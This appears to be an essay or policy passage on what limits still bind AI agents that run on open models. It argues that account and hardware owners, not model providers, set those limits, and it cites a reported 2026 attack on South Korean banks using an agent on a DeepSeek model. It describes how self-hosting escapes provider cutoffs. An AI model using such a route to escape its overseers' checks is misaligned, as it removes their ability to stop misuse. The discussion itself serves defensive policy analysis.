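The limits that still apply after an agent switches to an open model are those set by whoever owns the account, money or computer it tries to use. These limits also suit ordinary features such as unsupervised shopping, where the user is honest and wants to keep a bank account and an Amazon login. If every agent dropped OpenAI's check on purchases, banks could replace much of it.

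Criminals are different because they use other people's accounts and computers. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committees, citing public reports, write that the attackers used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, running on a DeepSeek model. If they ran that model on private hardware, no provider could have cut it off, and attackers who ignore hacking laws would also ignore a ban on Chinese models. The remaining protection was the banks' own security, and a few months' warning about what such agents can do would have been most useful there.
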